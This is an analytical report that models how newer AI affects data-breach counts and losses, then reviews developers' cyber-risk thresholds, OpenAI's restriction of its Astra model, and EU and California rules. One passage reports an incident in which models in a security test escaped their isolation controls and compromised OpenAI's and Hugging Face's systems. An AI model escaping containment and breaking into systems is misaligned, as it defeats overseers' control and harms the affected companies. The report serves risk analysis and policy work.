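This comparison sets the increase in one risk against the whole of another, so it does not tell an organisation where to spend its money. It does show that a modest percentage increase in a common route can add more breaches than a rare route causes in total. The difference between AI raising insider misuse by 5 per cent and by 30 per cent is less than one breach in 100.

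### Substitution

Some of the 13.7 added exploitation breaches would have happened anyway. If half of the victims would otherwise have been breached through a stolen password, the net addition from exploitation falls to 6.8, and the total for all routes falls from 23.2 to 16.4.

Verizon compared ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials and found that 73 per cent had a leak within the year. Half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. But small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks in a year and larger ones about 20, so most leaks evidently don't lead to a breach, and the 73 per cent figure doesn't show how many victims were breached through a password.

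This kind of substitution is also limited, because an added exploitation breach can replace a credential breach only if that credential breach was going to happen, and the baseline has only 11.4 of them. In the central case, exploitation replaces 6.8 credential breaches and AI adds 1.7, so the total would fall by almost half, to 6.3. Recent records have moved in that direction, though other causes could explain this.

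In the high case, half of the 54.6 added exploitation breaches is 27.3, more than twice the number of credential breaches they could replace, so substitution from stolen passwords can offset at most about a fifth of the increase. The argument that attackers would have got in anyway is therefore a good one only against small estimates of AI's effect.

### Overlapping causes and defenders

Counting breaches by their first step puts each one in a single row, but an analyst can still count AI's effect twice when setting the multipliers. For example, a criminal might use AI to phish a password and sell it to someone who logs in with it. The analyst could then raise the multiplier for phishing because of the email and the multiplier for credential abuse because of the login, even though AI added only one breach.

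Verizon's new pretexting category includes nearly a fifth of the cases that used to count as credential abuse, which gives a rough idea of the scale. Removing a fifth of the additions for phishing, pretexting and credential abuse lowers the estimate by 0.9 breaches.

A worse mistake would be to use the 39 per cent share of breaches that involve credential abuse at any stage while still counting the other routes in full. About 34 of the 88 external breaches would then be in the credential row, and 23 of those would also be counted in another row.

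Defenders' use of AI affects the whole total, not only the added breaches. If it prevents *5 per cent* of all breaches, beyond what it already prevented in 2025, it takes 5.8 off the total. In an article on its cost study, IBM (2026) suggests that many companies still use AI reactively, after suspicious activity appears. Used this way, AI does more to limit the damage from a break-in than to prevent one, which is a reason to keep the correction small.

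The correction could grow. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used advanced models to search its own cloud systems for mistakes. An outsider could attempt a similar search, but the owner can look from the inside and fix what the models find.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by attackers and staff using AI | 1.4 | 23.2 | 94.6 |
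| Exploitation breaches that replace others | −0.7 (*half*) | −6.8 (*half*) | −10.9 (*a fifth*) |
| Counted twice | 0 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Prevented by defenders' AI | −10.1 (*10%*) | −5.8 (*5%*) | 0 (*none*) |
| Net change in breaches | −9.4 | 9.7 | 79.2 |

In the central estimate, newer AI adds about 10 breaches to every 100. The true figure is unlikely to be as extreme as the low or high column, because each combines assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction. But the low column is negative, meaning that AI reduces breaches overall, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. In the central case, defenders would have to prevent 13 per cent of all breaches to cancel AI's effect.

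### From breaches to losses

If every breach cost the same, the ranking by loss would match the ranking by count, with privilege misuse last. Suppose instead that *once every three years* an insider causes a breach that costs *100 times* as much as an ordinary one. That adds 33 ordinary breaches' worth of loss to the average year. If mass exploitation of a single flaw causes an equally large loss equally often, it adds another 33:

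| Yearly loss, in ordinary breaches | All breaches cost the same | One rare insider breach | Rare insider breach and mass exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege misuse, baseline | 3.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Exploitation, baseline | 27.3 | 27.3 | 60.3 |
| Added to privilege misuse by AI | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Added to exploitation by AI, after substitution | 6.8 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

One expensive insider breach every three years moves privilege misuse from last place to first, ahead of even the breaches of unknown origin. Adding the mass-exploitation event returns exploitation to first place. The last two rows apply the central multipliers to both rare and ordinary breaches, and exploitation stays ahead throughout. With the high multiplier for misuse, however, AI would add 10.9 to insider losses, more than the 6.8 it adds to exploitation losses without the mass event.

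AI can also raise losses without adding any breaches, and a table of breach counts would not show the increase. Suppose a script lets one insider every three years take the whole customer database instead of a few hundred files, making the loss 100 times larger. That adds as much loss to the average year as 33 ordinary breaches, which is more than the 23.2 breaches that AI adds in the central case before any corrections.

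Losses a hundred times the median do happen. In the insurance claims that Verizon analysed, a loss that size would be $8.3 million, and 2.5 per cent of claims exceeded $5 million. Cyentia Institute groups insider misuse with accidental disclosure and gives a median loss of only $6,900 for 2024, but one loss in ten exceeded $1.6 million, more than 230 times the median. For system intrusions, the median was $1.3 million, and the top tenth of losses started at less than six times that. Most insider and accidental cases therefore cause small losses and a few cause very large ones, but the combined figures don't show whether the large losses come from accidents or deliberate thefts.

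Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 extreme loss events from 2015 to 2019, with a median loss of $47 million. Insider misuse barely appeared. Exploits of known flaws appeared in 22 events, which accounted for about $8 billion of the $18 billion total. This supports giving exploitation a larger tail of extreme losses than insider misuse, although the events are old and the study would miss any insider theft that nobody traced.

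More recent insurance data point the other way. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) puts known vulnerabilities at 7 per cent of the insurer's losses this year, down from 25 per cent in the second half of 2024. If exploitation caused only 7 per cent of the group's losses, the central estimate for exploitation would add less than 2 per cent to total losses, compared with 6.8 per cent to the number of breaches. The data cover only one insurer's clients, and the category excludes flaws that nobody knew about before the attack. The share also fell by almost three quarters in under two years, which makes it an unreliable basis for next year's estimate.

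Ponemon's average costs per incident are similar for malicious-insider and credential-theft incidents, so using them would leave these two routes in the same order as the breach counts. The averages also don't show whether the cost comes from many similar incidents or from one disaster.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, moves the net figure of 9.7 as follows:

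| Input | Range tried | Net added breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for exploitation | *1.05* to *3* | 3.9 to 44.7 |
| Multiplier for other or unknown | *1* to *1.5* | 5.4 to 19.6 |
| Breaches prevented by defenders' AI | *10%* to *none* | 3.9 to 15.5 |
| Added exploitation that replaces other breaches | *80%* to *none* | 5.8 to 16.2 |
| Multiplier for phishing | *1* to *1.8* | 8.6 to 17.2 |
| Multiplier for privilege misuse | *1* to *1.3* | 9.5 to 10.5 |

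(At the top of the first row, substitution drops to a fifth because of the ceiling.)

The estimate depends far more on the multiplier for exploitation than on anything else. Better evidence on how AI changes the number of successful break-ins through newly published flaws would therefore narrow the estimate more than another phishing experiment would. Investigators can reduce the uncertainty in the second row only by identifying the first step in more breaches.

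Incident-response firms put exploitation's share of breaches at anywhere from 22 to 32 per cent, but the disagreement matters little. Using Verizon's 31 per cent, exploitation's net addition is 6.8 breaches before allowing for defenders. It would be 4.8 at 22 per cent and 7.0 at 32 per cent.

The estimated cost depends about as much on the average loss per breach as on the exploitation multiplier. At $1 million per breach, the lower bound from Verizon's claims, 9.7 extra breaches cost the group $9.7 million a year. At IBM's average of $4.99 million, they cost $48 million. At the Cyentia Institute's average of $14 million, which is 23 times its median, they would cost $136 million. Cyentia's data come from public records, where large losses are probably easier to find, so its average is likely too high for an ordinary company.

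### Two different organisations

An average across 2,000 organisations may not describe any of them well. For example, 1,000 might leave internet-facing systems unpatched and have four times the usual number of exploitation breaches. The other 1,000 might patch promptly but give many employees privileged access, with a quarter of the usual exploitation breaches and five times the usual privilege misuse.

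| Breaches a year per 1,000 companies | Average | Unpatched systems | Well patched, many privileged staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 13.7 | 54.6 | 3.4 |
| Privilege misuse | 1.7 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| All other routes | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Total without the newer AI | 50 | 91 | 46.6 |
| Net added by AI | 4.8 | 26.2 | 2.9 |

For the unpatched companies, substitution again cancels only a fifth of the added exploitation, because they have few credential breaches to replace. They are also assumed to get no benefit from defensive AI, since a company that cannot install updates is unlikely to be using AI well. AI raises their yearly chance of a breach from about 9.1 to 11.7 per cent.

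The result depends on which flaws they have left open. If attack code for all of them is already in circulation, AI may add very little. But Verizon found that attackers tend to lose interest in old flaws. Once a flaw has gone unexploited for a month, the chance that attackers will exploit it again within 30 days drops by about half, and it keeps falling for about a year. One likely reason is that attackers can maintain only so many exploits at once. Verizon's analysts note that AI could raise that limit. A company with a long backlog of forgotten flaws would then lose the protection it had from attackers' fading interest.

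The well-patched companies have only 2.9 more breaches per 1,000, and few of those come from insiders. But if one in ten of their misuse breaches costs 100 times the usual amount, privilege misuse costs them as much as 93 ordinary breaches a year, more than twice the cost of everything else. Raising the number of misuse breaches by 5 per cent would add the equivalent of less than 5 ordinary breaches. If AI instead helped insiders take more data, so that one in five misuse breaches was this expensive, it would add the equivalent of 84. Such a company should care more about how much data one employee can copy before anyone notices than about whether AI creates more dishonest employees.

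### Shared flaws, new attacks and newer models

Multipliers can only scale attacks that already occur. The table therefore has no row for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, which would need a separate scenario.

The calculation also assumes that breaches happen independently. Under that assumption, chance would typically move a yearly total of 100 up or down by about 10, so the central estimate of 9.7 extra breaches would not stand out in a single year. But many victims depend on the same suppliers, so yearly totals probably vary more than this. Third parties played a part in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 30 per cent a year earlier.

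Suppose that *once in ten years* a flaw in widely used software exposes *300* of the group's 2,000 members. That averages 30 breaches a year, although nine years out of ten would have none. If AI made such an event *twice as likely*, it would add an average of 30 breaches a year, three times the central estimate. Even so, several years of data could easily show no change.

An insurer or a government also has to pay for all 300 at once. In Cyentia Institute's set of extreme events, the NotPetya attack alone caused $3.5 billion of losses, nearly a fifth of the total. The largest software supply-chain claims in Verizon's study were over $100 million each and had reached their policy limits, so the true losses were higher. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) covered the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed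 to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99 per cent of the recorded losses.

The multipliers will soon be out of date. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models can reliably complete grows almost sixfold in a year. Breaches need not grow in proportion, because attackers take time to adopt new tools and many already break in without them. But a multiplier based on a trial from last winter reflects models that attackers have already replaced. It makes sense to recalculate the multipliers whenever a much stronger model becomes free to download.

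## How developers and regulators use marginal risk

The leading AI developers mostly decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards by testing what it can do, rather than estimating how many breaches it would add. They do this because future harm is too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Capabilities are a less direct guide to risk, but developers can test them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each member has published a framework that sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model needs more testing or more protection.

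### Three developers' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development.

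Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to the marginal-risk formula. As the Forum quotes it, a model crosses the threshold when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The Forum's report listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the company rewrote its policy 11 days after the report's date. Anthropic deals with cyberattacks in a separate framework that it published to comply with a California law.

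| Threshold | What counts | Whose uplift | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Not stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-days in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack | Mostly the model acting alone | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift to add severe expected harm | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, main policy | No cyber threshold | – | – |

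OpenAI makes its comparison earlier, when it decides which categories of risk to track. It tracks a category only if AI could bring about a severe outcome that attackers could not achieve at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Cybersecurity met that condition, and OpenAI does not repeat the comparison in the two thresholds.

Other members of the Forum are more specific. Amazon's threshold requires material uplift beyond publicly available research and tools for someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Most frameworks focus on people with little skill, and the Forum notes that they generally neglect the skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most harm. This could be a serious gap, given how much AI helped the experienced testers in Yu and colleagues' trial.

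The thresholds depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which the Forum admits nobody has defined precisely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's earlier policy scored highest, at 34 per cent.

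In practice, the decision is a judgement based on several tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders reviews the results, can ask for deeper testing by experts, and makes a recommendation to top management. The Forum suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than "other available baseline resources" at certain difficult tasks, such as finding a zero-day or writing complex malware. This is a marginal comparison, but its result depends on which resources the developer chooses.

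Developers use breach records mainly to decide which attacks to worry about. The Forum recommends Mandiant's *M-Trends* for this purpose, but everything the Forum lists as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is a capability.

The thresholds also leave out most of the harm that the worked estimate covers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At IBM's average cost per breach, the 22,624 breaches in Verizon's latest data would cost about $113 billion. A model could double the number of recorded breaches and still not cause severe harm by this definition, though counting unrecorded breaches would bring the damage closer to the threshold.

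### OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model the company had designated Critical.

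Marginal risk played a part only through the definition of the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI reserves that level for a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so a model that reaches it adds risk by definition. The August announcement does not estimate how many attackers would use Astra or how many more organisations they would breach. It cites no breach records and does not mention data theft by insiders.

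One real break-in did influence OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, names the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as two developments that showed the growing risk. In that incident, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in a security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. The incident shows that a model can escape a test and break into another company, but one case is little evidence of how often criminals would succeed with Astra.

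Breach data would probably not have changed Astra's rating, because the threshold concerns capability. It could have helped with the next decision, how long to restrict access. Organisations take a median of 43 days to patch a known exploited flaw, so a restriction of a few weeks would give defenders very little time.

OpenAI may soon apply different rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

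### What the law asks

In Europe, developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The evaluation group METR based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. The template turns the Code's requirements into a company policy. It defines the risk of "cyber offence" as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they can do. "Lowering" and "increasing" imply a comparison, but the definition does not specify one.

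The template's comparisons are more explicit where it exempts models from certain duties. A developer does not have to give independent evaluators access to a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The security requirements, such as protection against theft, do not apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This second exemption follows from marginal risk, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But as stronger open-weight models are released, the exemption covers more models.

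California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a category that includes the large models behind chatbots). It also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

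The first exclusion in effect sets a baseline for comparison. A developer cannot use it to excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives them. It covers only information, so it does not help in judging an agent that carries out an attack itself. The financial limit equals about 200 breaches at IBM's figure for the average cost of a breach, and 200 separate breaches may not count as a single incident.

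These laws leave the companies' thresholds vague. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Publishing a framework lets outsiders check whether a company follows its own rules, but few actions would clearly break a rule that refers to "significant" uplift.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators go further and require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. A developer could meet such a requirement by running a small trial with novices and truthfully reporting no statistically significant effect. That result would be much harder to present as evidence of safety if the developer also had to state the comparator, the participants' skill and the confidence interval.

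### The moving baseline

Small increases in risk compound quickly when several companies are releasing models. If six developers each release three models a year, and each release raises the existing risk by 5 per cent, the risk is 141 per cent higher after all 18 releases. Even a yearly limit for each company might not prevent this, because one company's three releases add only about 16 per cent.

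The comparison also treats competitors' decisions as fixed. If one company's release encourages another to follow, the first release adds more risk than the comparison measures. Even if a developer is right that someone else will soon release an equally capable model, waiting avoids roughly the extra harm per month multiplied by the number of months until that model appears. If a model would add $10 million of harm a month and open-weight models are seven months behind, withholding it avoids about $70 million of harm, or more if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

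OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's. The last condition stops OpenAI from matching its least careful competitor, but that competitor's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI can reduce its own.

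Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic has dropped this as a general commitment in its current policy, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It can now justify going ahead partly by citing the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

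Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from becoming part of that baseline. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the example of the 18 releases, a rule that limited the total increase to 100 per cent would block the fifteenth release.

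A fixed baseline can overstate the risk that a later model adds. A nineteenth model that only matched the eighteenth would add nothing, but it would still be 141 per cent worse than the starting point. Blocking it would not reduce the harm while the others stayed on the market. The baseline also becomes harder to reconstruct over time, because researchers could take AI away from volunteers but could not restore the software flaws and security habits of 2021.

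It is better to report both the increase in risk over existing models, which shows what one company can achieve by withholding a release, and the increase since a fixed year, which shows whether the industry as a whole needs tighter rules. No developer can settle the question of industry-wide rules alone.

### The argument from insiders and weak passwords

Some people doubt that better hacking tools will make much difference to data breaches, because organisations are already so easy to breach. Insiders and stolen passwords already cause many breaches, and the attacker who got into 600 FortiGate devices needed only common passwords.

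A large number of breaches from existing causes does not cancel the breaches that AI adds. In the worked estimate, newer AI adds about 10 breaches to every 100. If insiders caused 24 of those breaches instead of 12, the baseline would rise to 112 and AI would still add about 10, although the percentage increase would fall from about 10% to 9%. Existing weaknesses can also make AI more harmful, since a model that exploits unpatched software does more damage where more software is unpatched. AI adds less to some other attacks, because a criminal who already has a password does not need a zero-day.

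Bribery is also hard to scale. Each insider can open only one employer's records, and anyone a criminal approaches might report him. If, for illustration, one person in ten did so, a criminal who approached 20 people would have an 88 per cent chance of being reported. AI agents can work on many targets at once. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attempts, though most people cannot use that model without its safeguards. This objection about scale is weaker for stolen passwords, which criminals already buy in bulk.

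Past frequencies are also a poor guide to the risk from a new capability. OpenAI's framework says that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Waiting for breach records would take too long. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, its first report to cover a full year after Astra's September announcement will appear in spring 2028. By then, at the pace AISI estimated in February, models could complete tasks almost twenty times as long.

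An insider risk that is negligible now can also become important later. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect models from sophisticated insiders, partly because it reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that many people were more likely to gain unguarded access by bypassing its safeguards than through theft. The current policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers guard even against malicious employees with the highest level of access.

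Defenders reasonably reply that an organisation that ignores the baseline will spend its money badly. In the central estimate, phishing and credential abuse cause 28.6 breaches across the group, including 3.1 that newer AI adds. A second login check that stopped half of all these breaches would prevent about 14, while a product that stopped half of only the AI-added breaches would prevent fewer than 2. The login check also works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing email. OpenAI's own policy proposals call for work on insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which are all decades-old problems.

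This reply applies to the insurer's decision, which differs from the developer's. The insurer cannot control which models exist, so it should spend money wherever that prevents the most harm, whatever the cause. OpenAI can decide who gets to use Astra, but it cannot make the insurer's contractor put a login on the customer database. It therefore needs to know how much harm Astra would add, given how many databases and servers organisations have left unprotected.
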